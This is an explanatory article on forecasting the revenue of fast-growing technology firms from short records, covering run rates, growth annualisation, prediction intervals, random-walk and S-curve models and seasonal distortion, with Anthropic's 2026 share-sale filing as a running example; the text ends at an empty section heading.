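# Forecasting the revenue of fast-growing technology firms from short records

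## Revenue, run rates and growth rates: the terms of the problem

Revenue forecasting means estimating how much a firm will sell in some future period. An analyst can draw on decades of accounts for an established company, but a young software or internet company whose sales double or triple every year may have published only a few quarters of results, nearly all of them showing rapid growth. Forecasters have to estimate the next few years of revenue from that short record.

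A short revenue record yields few growth rates. Each rate compares two figures, so six quarters of revenue give only five quarter-to-quarter rates. Monthly figures give seventeen rates, but they cover the same eighteen months and hold no information about a recession or a price war that has not yet happened. The business may also have changed so much during the period that the early and late figures describe different businesses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in the filing that models released within the previous six months had earned over 80% of third-quarter revenue.

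### Who needs the forecasts

Investors need revenue forecasts because most of the price of a fast-growing firm is for sales that have not happened yet. To estimate that share, Cape Fear Advisors multiplied Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue by four, valued the result at what the market then paid per dollar of Alphabet's and Meta's revenue, and treated the rest of the price as payment for growth. At $2 trillion, the top of the valuations under discussion that October, growth accounted for 71% to 77% of the price.

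The firm itself has to forecast because it buys ahead of demand. AI developers rent computing capacity under contracts that run for years. Some of Anthropic's contracts require payment even if it uses less capacity than it ordered, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these fixed commitments with Anthropic's customer contracts, since many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

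The supplier in such a contract must build the data centre now and collect the money later. Amazon and Alphabet both sell Anthropic computing power and own large stakes in it, so they are exposed to its revenue in two ways. A bank that finances the chips gets back at most its loan with interest, however well the borrower does, so it cares mainly about how low revenue might fall.

### Measures of revenue

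Recognised revenue is the sales that a firm counts for a stated past period under accounting rules, which in the United States are the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). A firm that sells a one-year subscription for $1,200 on 1 October recognises $300 of it by 31 December, even if the customer paid in full on the first day.

A run rate, also called annualised revenue, is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Firms usually multiply the latest month's revenue by 12, so a firm that sells $2 million in March has a run rate of $24 million. Some firms calculate it differently. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*. The 28-day window is useful because it always contains four of each day of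 the week, whereas a calendar month may include an extra weekend.

For a growing firm the run rate exceeds the revenue of the past year, often by a lot. Suppose a firm sells $1 million in January and 10% more each month. Its recognised revenue for the year is $21.4 million, but it brings in $2.85 million in December, which makes the run rate $34.2 million. The firm would take in $34.2 million over the following year if sales stayed at December's level, and $67.1 million if they kept growing by 10% a month. Anthropic's figures for 2025 show a similar gap. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives $4.585 billion of recognised revenue for the year and a run rate of $9 billion at the end of it.

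Because the window is so short, one unusual month can distort a run rate. In May 2026 an AI consultant told the news site Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in a single month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that multiplying that month's spending by twelve adds $6 billion to a run rate. Ehsan lists several cautions from Anthropic's filing: the run rate is not a forecast, no outsider has verified it, holidays can affect it, and it can include fees from customers the company later finds to have violated its usage policies.

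Other firms annualise different quantities. Commvault, which sells data-protection software, reports annualised recurring revenue, the yearly value of all contracts active at the end of a period. The SaaS CFO's *CFO's Guide to Disclosing Headline ARR Numbers* recommends Commvault's definition as a model. Some firms annualise bookings, or signed customer orders, as Augment notes in *Anthropic's S-1*. Two companies' run rates may therefore not be comparable, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* gives this caution about Anthropic and OpenAI.

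The US Securities and Exchange Commission addressed company-defined measures in general in its *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (Federal Register, 2020). It expects a company to define such a measure clearly and explain how it is calculated. A company that changes the method should consider disclosing the difference, the reason and the effect, and perhaps restating earlier figures. These disclosures matter in a record of only six quarters, because a change of definition in the fourth quarter can look like a burst of growth.

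Recognised revenue is also ambiguous when a firm sells through a partner. Gross revenue includes the partner's share, and net revenue excludes it. If a customer pays $100 for software through an online marketplace that keeps $20, the software firm's gross revenue is $100, with the $20 as an expense, and its net revenue is $80. Firms cannot freely choose which figure to report. Under the American standard, as described in SF Magazine's *revenue recognition update* (2016), a company must determine whether it provides the product itself, as principal, or arranges for someone else to provide it, as agent. According to KPMG's *FASB finalizes amendments to principal-agent guidance in new revenue standard* (2016), this depends on who controls the product before the customer receives it.

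Gross and net revenue can grow at different rates. For example, a firm might have $50 million of direct sales and $50 million of sales through a partner that keeps a fifth. If direct sales stay flat and partner sales triple, gross revenue rises 100%, from $100 million to $200 million, while net revenue rises 89%, from $90 million to $170 million.

### Measures of growth

Sequential growth is measured against the previous period, and year-on-year growth is measured against the same period one year earlier. The table gives both for an invented firm with six quarters of revenue.

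| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Sequential growth | Year-on-year growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | | |
| 2 | 5.0 | 25% | |
| 3 | 6.5 | 30% | |
| 4 | 8.0 | 23.1% | |
| 5 | 11.0 | 37.5% | 175% |
| 6 | 13.2 | 20% | 164% |

Year-on-year growth responds to a change in sales more slowly than sequential growth does, because it combines the last four sequential rates, three of which come from earlier quarters. In quarter 6 the firm had its slowest sequential growth on record, yet year-on-year growth fell only from 175% to 164%. If sales then stayed at $13.2 million in quarter 7, year-on-year growth would still be 103%. Sequential growth would fall to zero immediately, but it also reflects quirks of timing, so a holiday lull can look like the end of rapid growth.

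The observation window is the stretch of past data from which a forecaster estimates a growth rate. For the invented firm, quarter 6 alone gives 20% a quarter, and all six quarters give an average of 27%. Extrapolation extends a pattern in past data beyond the last observation. At 20% a quarter the firm would reach $27.4 million in quarter 10, and at 27% it would reach $34.3 million. Cape Fear Advisors open their analysis with an old joke about extrapolation from Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* (1883), in which Twain extends a 176-year trend in the river's shortening a million years back and seven centuries forward.

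### Compounding and the logarithmic scale

To compare a monthly growth rate with a quarterly or yearly one, analysts convert them all to yearly rates. Dallas Fed's *Annualizing data* defines the result as the change over a year if the variable kept growing at the given rate. The calculation divides the latest month by the month before, raises the ratio to the twelfth power and subtracts one. For growth of 10% a month:

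1.10¹² − 1 = 2.14, or 214% a year.

Multiplying monthly growth of 10% by twelve gives 120% a year, which is too low because each month's growth builds on the months before it. Quarterly growth compounds four times a year. Multiplying instead of compounding makes little difference at the growth rates of national economies. In an example from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), growth of about 1% in a quarter becomes about 4% a year by either method. The difference is large for a start-up, since growth of 40% a quarter compounds to 284% a year but multiplying by four gives only 160%.

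Over a longer window, BEA uses a variant of the compound-interest formula. It divides the last figure by the first, raises the ratio to the power m/n, where m is the number of periods in a year and n the number of periods elapsed, and subtracts 1. For the invented firm this gives (13.2/4.0)^(4/5) − 1, or 160% a year. The formula uses only the first and last of the six figures, so the four in between don't affect the result, and an unusually weak first quarter raises it just as an unusually strong last quarter does.

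The word "annualised" thus covers two calculations with conflicting assumptions. Annualised revenue assumes that sales stay at the latest level for a year, while an annualised growth rate assumes that they keep growing at the latest pace. MeasuringWorth's *Annualized Growth Rate* notes that over short periods this growth rate is itself an extrapolation. It is not always clear from news reports which calculation was used, and conventions differ even among statistical offices. According to Econbrowser's *some economic data release conventions* (2020), the United States publishes quarterly growth in national output at an annual rate and Europe does not, so the same quarterly growth might appear as 4% in the United States and 1% in Europe.

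BEA also does not annualise some of its series. It reports changes in corporate profits at quarterly rates because profits are volatile and annual rates may mislead, and it reports monthly series at monthly rates because annual rates exaggerate the movements too much. A young firm's monthly sales are usually far more erratic than a nation's income, so annualising them is a bigger problem. Growth of 8% a month compounds to 152% a year and growth of 12% to 290%, and one large customer can easily account for the difference. According to the Dallas Fed, analysts generally annualise growth only when the data have no seasonal pattern or after removing it.

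Steady compounding is hard to judge on an ordinary chart, where the curve bends ever more steeply upward whether growth is constant, speeding up or gently slowing. A logarithmic scale solves this by giving equal ratios equal distances: the step from $1 million to $2 million takes up as much room as the step from $50 million to $100 million. If revenue starts at R₀ and grows by a constant rate g each period, then after t periods

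R = R₀(1 + g)ᵗ, and so log R = log R₀ + t · log(1 + g).

On a logarithmic chart, revenue that grows at a constant rate g follows a straight line whose slope depends only on g. At 10% a month, revenue doubles about every 7.3 months. If the growth rate falls, the line flattens, even if each period adds more dollars than the last. For example, a firm whose revenue goes from $10 million to $15 million, $21 million and $28 million adds $5 million, then $6 million, then $7 million. Its revenue seems to accelerate on an ordinary chart, but its growth rate falls from 50% to 40% to 33%, so the line flattens on a logarithmic chart.

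### Types of technology revenue

How far a recent growth rate can be trusted depends partly on what the firm sells, because some kinds of revenue can change much faster than others.

Subscription revenue changes slowest. A firm with 1,200 customers on annual contracts at $100 a month, with 100 contracts ending each month, has monthly revenue of $120,000. If every customer decided today to leave, that revenue would fall by $10,000 a month and take a year to reach zero. New sales also raise revenue gradually, because a new annual contract adds only a twelfth of its value to each month's revenue. Customers who pay month by month can leave sooner.

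Usage-based revenue depends on how much each customer consumes, as with cloud storage or the text that an AI model processes. It can multiply without any new customers if existing ones set software running on larger tasks, and it can fall just as fast. The analyst Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, called such revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Customers may cut their usage when they see the bill. Axios, in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), described corporate pushback on AI spending as a problem for every AI developer and a larger one for Anthropic, which relies heavily on business customers. Firms can use contracts to make usage revenue steadier. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers business customers lower rates if they accept multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel.

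Advertising revenue is the number of advertisements shown multiplied by the price of each. Advertisers on large internet platforms can usually change their bids and budgets from one day to the next. An app that shows 10 million advertisements a day at $5 per thousand earns $50,000 a day. If bids drop to $4, it earns $40,000 the next day with the same audience.

A marketplace earns a fee on trade between other people, so its revenue depends on the volume of trade and the size of the fee. A 12% fee on $10 million of sales brings in $1.2 million. Raising the fee to 15% increases revenue by a quarter with no additional sales, and a forecaster who sees only revenue may mistake that one-time increase for a trend.

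### The two errors

No firm can grow by 10% a month for long. Ten years at that rate would turn sales of $1 million a month into about $93 billion a month. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline, and it warned investors that its run rate could slow sharply. But a forecaster who knows that growth must slow still doesn't know when, and may predict the slowdown too early or too late.

A forecaster who expects a temporary spurt to last can lead a supplier to build capacity that nobody rents, and a lender may not get its loan back. A forecaster can also expect a slowdown that does not come. *It still doesn't look like there's an AI bubble* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in autumn 2025 sceptics doubted that AI companies already taking in billions of dollars could double or triple their revenue in a year, and that within months Anthropic's run rate had passed the company's own projection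 for 2026. When a forecast is too low, lenders lose little, but the firm loses customers it has no capacity to serve, and investors who stayed out miss the entire gain.

The two views can lead to very different forecasts even when both start from the same accounts. Cape Fear Advisors extrapolated the slowdown in Anthropic's third quarter and forecast about $82 billion of revenue for the next year. Using the slowest of the eight growth rates they had measured from the filing, they got about $193 billion. They judged that two more quarters would settle the starting level of revenue, but that the rest would take years.

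## How errors grow when a few quarters are projected forward

A forecast from six quarters of revenue can be badly wrong even if the firm's growth rate never changes. The forecaster must estimate that rate from a few uneven figures, and a small error in it compounds with each quarter forecast. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a prediction interval, the range that should contain the future figure with a stated probability, usually 95%.

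### Fitting a straight line

Since steady growth follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a simple way to forecast is to take the logarithm of each quarter's revenue, fit a straight line and extend it. The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The model behind it is

log Rₜ = a + bt + eₜ

where b is the growth rate and eₜ is the amount by which quarter t departs from the line. The model assumes that one quarter's departure has no effect on the next. If σ is the standard deviation of the departures, then a forecast made h quarters after the last of n quarters has an error variance of

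σ²[1 + 1/n + 12(h + (n − 1)/2)²/(n(n² − 1))].

This is the general formula for predicting a new observation from a regression, with the quarter numbers 1 to n as the explanatory variable. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* explains the general formula. The 1 in the bracket accounts for the future quarter's own scatter, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the line exactly. The 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the height of the line.

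The last term comes from uncertainty about the slope. A fitted line pivots around the middle of the record, so an error in the slope shifts the forecast by that error times the distance from the middle, which is h + (n − 1)/2 quarters. The factor 12/(n(n² − 1)) is the variance of the slope when σ is 1. It falls roughly with the cube of n, so going from six quarters to twelve cuts it by a factor of about eight.

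Suppose a firm has six quarters of revenue. Its fitted line reaches $10 million in the sixth quarter and rises by 25% a quarter, and actual revenue is typically about 10% above or below the line, so σ is 0.10 in natural logarithms. For a forecast four quarters ahead, the standard error is 0.10 × √(1 + 0.17 + 2.41) = 0.19. Because σ is itself estimated from six points, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, the multiplier from Student's t distribution with n − 2 = 4 degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96. The interval therefore extends 0.53 either way on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of e^0.53 = 1.7. The forecast is $24 million, with an interval from $14 million to $41 million.

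Two years ahead, the bracket grows to 7.47, and the slope contributes 6.3 of that. The forecast is $60 million and the factor is 2.1, so the interval runs from $28 million to $127 million.

These intervals are correct only if the exponential model is true and stays true. Penn State restricts the formula to values within the scope of the data, and a forecast is always outside it. The Hyndsight forecasting blog's post *Prediction intervals too narrow* lists four sources of uncertainty: random error, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process that produced the data will continue. The calculation above accounts for the first two, while most forecasting software accounts only for random error. The post reports a test in which nominal 95% intervals from one common family of methods contained the outcome only 71% to 87% of the time.

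### Shocks that last

In the straight-line model, an unusual quarter does not affect revenue in later quarters. If revenue is 10% below the line in March because a customer paid late, the best forecast for June is still on the line. But many changes in a firm's revenue persist. When a large subscriber leaves, the firm loses that revenue in every later quarter too, and growth resumes from the lower level.

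A random walk with drift describes revenue of this sort:

log Rₜ = log Rₜ₋₁ + μ + eₜ.

Each quarter adds the drift μ (the average growth rate) and a shock eₜ that permanently changes the level. The forecast starts from the latest figure and adds μ for each quarter ahead.

The error after h quarters includes the sum of h new shocks. Because the shocks are independent, their variances add up to hσ², as SMU's *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models* derives step by step. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from n − 1 growth rates, which leaves it with a variance of σ²/(n − 1). Over h quarters that error grows h-fold and its variance h²-fold. The total is

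σ²h(1 + h/(n − 1)).

For the same $10 million firm, σ is again 0.10, but it now means that quarterly growth varies by about ten percentage points around its average. Four quarters ahead, the variance is 7.2σ² and the interval is a factor of 2.1 either way, from $12 million to $51 million. Eight quarters ahead, the factor is 3.5 and the interval runs from $17 million to $211 million. The table gives the factors for shorter and longer records, all with σ = 0.10.

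| Quarters of data | Straight line, 1 year ahead | Straight line, 2 years ahead | Random walk, 1 year ahead | Random walk, 2 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Much of the difference between the fixed-trend and random-walk models disappears when the record is very short, because uncertainty about the growth rate dominates the error in both. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that when the parameters are known, the error variance stays bounded for a fixed trend and grows in proportion to the horizon for a random walk. When the parameters have to be estimated, the variance grows with the square of the horizon in both cases.

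*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested the random-walk formula on records of this length, using the yearly costs of 53 technologies, among them transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. The paper forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from each possible past date, using only the latest six years of data at that date, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts for independent shocks, because a year of unusually fast change tended to be followed by another. If a firm's growth shocks cluster in the same way, the one-year factor of 2.1 becomes about 2.9.

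Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which may behave differently from revenue. They also left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, a selection nobody could have made in advance. Among the technologies they kept, those whose costs fell faster also had larger shocks. If revenue behaves similarly, forecasts for fast-growing firms may have larger errors.

### Why six quarters cannot settle which model holds

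The invented firm in the previous section grew from $4.0 million to $13.2 million over its six quarters. A straight line fits the logarithms of its revenue with scatter of only 3%. The line's forecast for one year after the last quarter is $35.7 million, with a 95% interval of $31 million to $42 million. A random walk with drift, estimated from the same figures, forecasts $34.3 million, with an interval of $23 million to $51 million. For two years after the last quarter, the intervals are $76 million to $118 million for the line and $45 million to $175 million for the random walk.

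If revenue varies around a fixed line, a quarter of very fast growth leaves it above the line, so slow growth should follow as it returns. In a random walk, the next quarter's growth does not depend on the last quarter's. The firm's sequential growth alternated between below and above average, as it would tend to around a fixed line. But five independent growth rates also alternate this way about one time in ten, so the pattern is weak evidence for a fixed line.

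A close fit is also weak evidence of a trend. A random walk without drift has no trend, but it often wanders far enough from its starting point that a line seems to explain it. According to *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitting a line to such a series gives an R² of about 0.44 whatever its length, so the line appears to explain about 44% of the variation. Conventional tests also find trends in these series far too often.

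Economists use unit-root tests to check whether shocks are permanent. Diebold and Kilian found by simulation that choosing the model with such a test gives better forecasts than always assuming permanent shocks. But the tests need long records, and Farmer and Lafond judged most of their series, which often had 15 or 20 observations, much too short for unit-root testing.

A forecaster who picks the wrong model can badly misjudge the uncertainty of a forecast, and the output won't reveal the mistake. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, simulated series of 100 periods with average growth of 2.5% a period. When they fitted a straight line to data from a random walk, the regression's reported standard error for the growth rate was about a twelfth of the true one. When they fitted a random walk to data scattered around a fixed line,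 the reported standard error was about ten times too large. They also fitted both models to British national income from 1870 to 1993. The straight line's prediction intervals were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. The random walk forecast better at 25 and 50 years, but the line did better at 75 and 100. Since 124 years of data did not settle which model was better, six quarters of a firm's revenue will not either.

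A cautious forecaster would therefore use the random walk's intervals. Wrongly assuming that revenue returns to a line makes the intervals too narrow, which is the more dangerous mistake for a lender or a supplier. According to SMU's note, most economists consider the fixed-line intervals too optimistic for business data.

### Endpoints and start dates

A growth rate calculated with BEA's formula leaves out the quarters between the first and the last because the average of the successive changes in log revenue is

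[(y₂ − y₁) + (y₃ − y₂) + … + (yₙ − yₙ₋₁)]/(n − 1) = (yₙ − y₁)/(n − 1),

where y is the logarithm of revenue. Every figure except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Forecasting* calls the corresponding projection the drift method: it draws a line through the first and last observations and extends it.

If revenue really follows a random walk with constant drift, estimating growth from only the first and last quarters loses nothing, since the quarters between them hold no further information about the drift. Monthly figures for the same eighteen months also barely improve the estimate of the drift, although they help in estimating σ. If revenue instead scatters around a fixed line, chance deviations in the first and last quarters fully affect the estimated growth rate. With six quarters and 10% scatter, the standard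 error is 2.8 percentage points a quarter in logarithms, modestly worse than the 2.4 for least squares. Using only the latest quarter's growth raises the standard error to 14 points.

The larger risk is that growth has changed during the record and the endpoints don't show it. Suppose another invented firm's revenue went from $4.0 million to 9.0, 11.5, 12.5, 13.0 and 13.2 million. The first firm also went from $4.0 million to $13.2 million in five quarters, so both grew by an average of 27% a quarter. The table gives each firm's average sequential growth from different starting quarters to quarter 6, and its revenue a year later if that growth continued.

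| Start of window | Steady firm: growth | Steady firm: year-ahead revenue | Slowing firm: growth | Slowing firm: year-ahead revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 27.0% | $34.3 million | 27.0% | $34.3 million |
| Quarter 2 | 27.5% | $34.8 million | 10.0% | $19.4 million |
| Quarter 3 | 26.6% | $33.9 million | 4.7% | $15.9 million |
| Quarter 4 | 28.5% | $35.9 million | 2.8% | $14.7 million |
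| Quarter 5 | 20.0% | $27.4 million | 1.5% | $14.0 million |

Moving the start from quarter 1 to quarter 2 nearly halves the forecast for the slowing firm. Least squares doesn't solve the problem, since a straight line fitted to all six of the firm's figures still gives growth of 22.7% a quarter. A plot of the same figures clearly shows that growth had almost stopped.

Someone who wants to make a firm look good or bad can usually find a start date that helps. Starting and ending in different seasons also adds seasonal distortion. Even a careful analyst has to choose, as when Cape Fear Advisors measured eight growth rates from Anthropic's filing.

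In statistical theory, the longest window is best if the growth process is stable. Farmer and Lafond found that their forecast errors fell steadily as they lengthened the window from 4 years to 16. A young firm's growth may not be stable. If new products earn most of its revenue, as they did at Anthropic, the early quarters mostly reflect products that no longer matter much. A longer window reduces the noise but adds irrelevant data, so the analyst has to use evidence other than the revenue figures to decide when the present business began.

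### Growth with a ceiling

Exponential growth has no limit, but markets do. The logistic model adds one. If y is revenue per period, K the ceiling and r the initial growth rate, then

dy/dt = r·y(1 − y/K), and the growth rate is r(1 − y/K).

The solution to the logistic equation is y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), an S-curve that grows almost exponentially at first, reaches half its ceiling K at time t₀ and then levels off. Revenue rises by the most dollars per period at t₀, the inflection point.

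The growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling that the firm has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, growth is still 95% of its initial rate, and at 20% it is 80%. If a firm would grow by 25% a quarter without a ceiling and reaches 5% of its ceiling in the sixth quarter of its record, its sequential growth falls from 24.5% to 23.8% over that record. With 10% scatter, a growth rate estimated from six quarters has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is too large for the slowdown to be detected.

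The next table shows that firm's revenue projected from the sixth quarter with a ceiling of 20 times its current revenue, a ceiling of 200 times, and no ceiling. The figures are multiples of current revenue.

| Years ahead | Ceiling at 20 times | Ceiling at 200 times | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 30 | 36 |
| 6 | 18 | 103 | 212 |

The ceiling hardly affects the forecast in the first year, when uncertainty about the growth rate matters much more. By the fourth year the ceiling matters most, and the six quarters of data contain almost no information about it.

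Forecasters of new products often use a related model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. It describes how customers adopt a product for the first time. If F is the fraction of eventual customers who have adopted, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The factor 1 − F is the fraction who have not yet adopted. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt without influence from others. The coefficient of imitation, q, governs adoption through word of mouth, which strengthens as F rises. If p is zero, the equation is the logistic model with r = q. Multiplying F by m, the eventual size of the market, gives the number of customers.

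The model forecasts only the number of customers. Revenue also depends on how much each customer spends, which a forecaster has to estimate separately. *Quis pendit ipsa pretia* (2011), a valuation of Facebook, fitted three logistic curves to its user numbers. Assuming revenue of $3.50 per user per year, a 29% profit margin and a 5% discount rate, it valued the company at $15.3 billion in the base case, $20.2 billion with high growth and $32.9 billion with extreme growth. All three values depend on the $3.50 figure, but a firm can reach its ceiling in users and still multiply its revenue by earning more from each.

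User numbers may not follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve. *When games meet reality* (2012), a valuation of the games company Zynga, links revenue to the number of people who play each day. Because that number can fall and a logistic curve only rises, the study had to examine the company's games one at a time.

### Estimating the ceiling from early data

The mathematics above suggests that K should be hard to estimate from early data, and studies of actual estimates confirm it. Van Den Bulte and Lilien, in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997), examined how estimates of the Bass model change as more data arrive. Earlier studies had often put the ceiling close to the number of customers who had adopted by the last observation. Those estimates were probably too low, since they could be right only if many researchers had happened to study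 products just as their markets filled up.

Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated the Bass model for twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when the observed cumulative number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated market size rose by about 5% and the estimated coefficient of imitation fell by about 10%. The estimates drifted in the same way in simulations where the Bass model was exactly true, so a wrong model could not be the only cause. Van den Bulte and Lilien attributed the drift to data that contained too little information for the number of parameters. In conditions typical of marketing studies, the method could underestimate the market by 20% and overestimate imitation by 30%. Adding parameters to make the model more flexible increased the drift in six innovations.

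It is clearer that the estimates drift than which way they drift. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* used a more general model and found that the estimates could drift the opposite way, depending on whether the adoption curve was skewed towards early or late adopters. An analyst therefore can't reliably correct the estimated ceiling by adding a fifth.

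Logistic curves have the same problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) explains that early data reflect the equation's growth term but contain little or no information about the damping term that later slows growth, so a little noise in the early figures produces enormous uncertainty about the ceiling and the inflection point. The handbook *Forecasting* (2020) describes a study of 35,000 S-curves fitted to simulated noisy data, which produced tables of the uncertainty in each parameter. It also warns that a fitted curve will flatten "as early and as low" as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It advises preferring the answer with the highest ceiling, which the forecaster usually gets by giving recent data more weight.

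An exponential curve has no ceiling, so it will eventually overshoot. An S-curve fitted early tends to place the ceiling just above the latest revenue figure and predict a slowdown that may not come for years. With a short record, adding a ceiling to the model can therefore replace an overestimate with an underestimate.

*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that no unbiased statistical method can estimate the ceiling, the market size N, with reasonable accuracy until about N^(2/3) customers have joined. The proof uses a version of the Bass model in which customers join at random moments, and it holds even if the forecaster observes every adoption and already knows all the other parameters.

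A rough calculation explains the exponent. After k of N potential customers have joined, the shrinking pool of remaining customers has slowed growth by a fraction of about k/N. Random timing makes the measured growth rate uncertain by a fraction of about 1/√k. The slowdown becomes visible only when k/N exceeds 1/√k, that is, when k exceeds N^(2/3).

In a market of N customers, the forecaster has to wait until about N^(2/3) have adopted, which is 10,000 customers, or 1%, in a market of one million. Growth by imitation is nearly exponential up to that point, so the time to reach a given number of customers depends on the logarithm of that number. The logarithm of N^(2/3) is two-thirds of the logarithm of N, so when imitation drives adoption, the wait is about two-thirds of the time until new adoptions peak. It is shorter if many customers adopt on their own initiative. Estimates from sales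 data on Amazon products followed the pattern that the theory predicts.

In the best case, a forecaster has to wait until two-thirds of the way to the peak. In the model, randomness averages out as customers accumulate, so a firm with 10,000 customers would grow very smoothly. Real quarterly revenue is much noisier, because a price change or one large contract can move it by 10% whatever the firm's size, so forecasters have to wait longer.

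Baek and colleagues found that the parameters other than market size, including the rate of imitation, are easy to learn. Forecasters can therefore make progress by estimating market size from information outside the sales record, such as the number of firms that could use the software and what they now spend on the task. The forecast is then only as good as the outside estimate. The proof by Baek and colleagues doesn't rule out this approach, since it covers only methods that don't build in such information. Other forecasters use a damped trend, in which the growth rate shrinks by a fixed proportion each period, to avoid estimating a ceiling.

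### Successive S-curves

An S-curve describes one product in one market. A firm that launches new products can start another curve before the previous one levels off, so its total revenue may look like steady exponential growth. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts the inventor Ray Kurzweil's argument that each technology levels off but successive ones form "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, with exponential growth overall. The research group Epoch AI has interpreted AI developers' revenue as a stack of S-curves.

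Suppose a firm launches a long series of products, and each product's revenue follows a logistic curve. Each product has a ceiling four times as high as the previous one's and reaches half its ceiling four quarters after the previous product reached half of its own. Shifting the whole series by four quarters then multiplies total revenue by four, so the total grows by an average of 4^(1/4) − 1, or about 41%, a quarter over the long run. If a young product's revenue grows by 123% a quarter, total growth stays between 40% and 43% in every quarter. On a logarithmic chart, total revenue would be very nearly a straight line, even though every product's revenue eventually levels off.

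The long-run growth rate in this construction depends only on how much larger each product is than the last and how often new ones arrive, not on how fast any single product grows. A forecaster who extrapolates the total therefore assumes that the next product will be large enough and arrive on time.

A forecaster who fits one S-curve to the total makes the opposite assumption, that no further products will come. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for measuring firms' use of AI, calls the result "low ceiling bias" and replaces the single curve with three overlapping ones. Their ceilings of 4.0, 3.5 and 2.5 add up to 10, the same as the single curve's ceiling. The change therefore allows for new waves of technology but still fixes in advance how high they can rise.

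Revenue can also be the product of several S-curves. A software firm's revenue is the number of customers times the tasks each one runs times the revenue per task, and each factor may follow its own S-curve. If all three grow by 10% a quarter, revenue grows by 33%. When the number of customers levels off, growth falls to 21%, and when tasks per customer level off too, it falls to 10%. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proves more generally that the product of several S-curves grows exponentially until the first of them reaches its inflection point, then grows at a declining rate as one after another flattens, and levels off once the last has flattened.

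The end of such a sequence is hard to predict. In the earlier example of a firm with a series of products, suppose the product with a ceiling of $160 million a quarter is the last. Total revenue still grows by 36% in the quarter before that product reaches half its ceiling, and a forecaster could easily mistake the drop from 41% for ordinary variation. Growth then falls to 32%, 24%, 14% and 7% over the next four quarters.

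## Seasonality and base effects in a short record

Some of the variation in a firm's revenue is seasonal, meaning it recurs at the same time each year, as when online shopping rises before Christmas. Statisticians with many years of data can estimate this pattern and remove it, which is called seasonal adjustment. A forecaster with six quarters of data has seen each season only once or twice, and can easily mistake a seasonal rise for faster growth or a seasonal dip for a slowdown.

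### How a strong fourth quarter distorts growth rates

Suppose a firm's underlying revenue starts at $10 million a quarter and grows by a steady 40% a year, or 8.8% a quarter. Actual revenue is 5% below this trend in the first three quarters of each year and 15% above it in the fourth, so the seasonal factors are 0.95 and 1.15.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Sequential growth | Sequential growth, annualised | Year-on-year growth |
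|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.50 | | | |
| 2 | 10.33 | 8.8% | 40% | |
| 3 | 11.24 | 8.8% | 40% | |
| 4 | 14.80 | 31.7% | 201% | |
| 5 | 13.30 | −10.1% | −35% | 40% |
| 6 | 14.47 | 8.8% | 40% | 40% |

The firm's underlying growth never changes, yet its annualised growth rate goes from 40% to about 200% and then to −35% within three quarters. Annualising makes the seasonal distortion much worse because it compounds the fourth quarter's jump as if it happened every quarter.

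The run rate is distorted too. Fourth-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $59.2 million, and the next quarter's is $53.2 million, so the run rate drops by 10% while the business grows. The U.S. Census Bureau avoids this by adjusting for seasonality first. According to its *Seasonal Adjustment Questions and Answers*, the annual rate for a quarter is the seasonally adjusted value multiplied by four. For this firm, dividing $14.80 million by 1.15 and multiplying by four gives $51.5 million, and the adjusted rate rises to $56.0 million in the next quarter. Companies normally skip the seasonal adjustment when they calculate a run rate, and a young company could not do it reliably.

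### Separating the season from the trend

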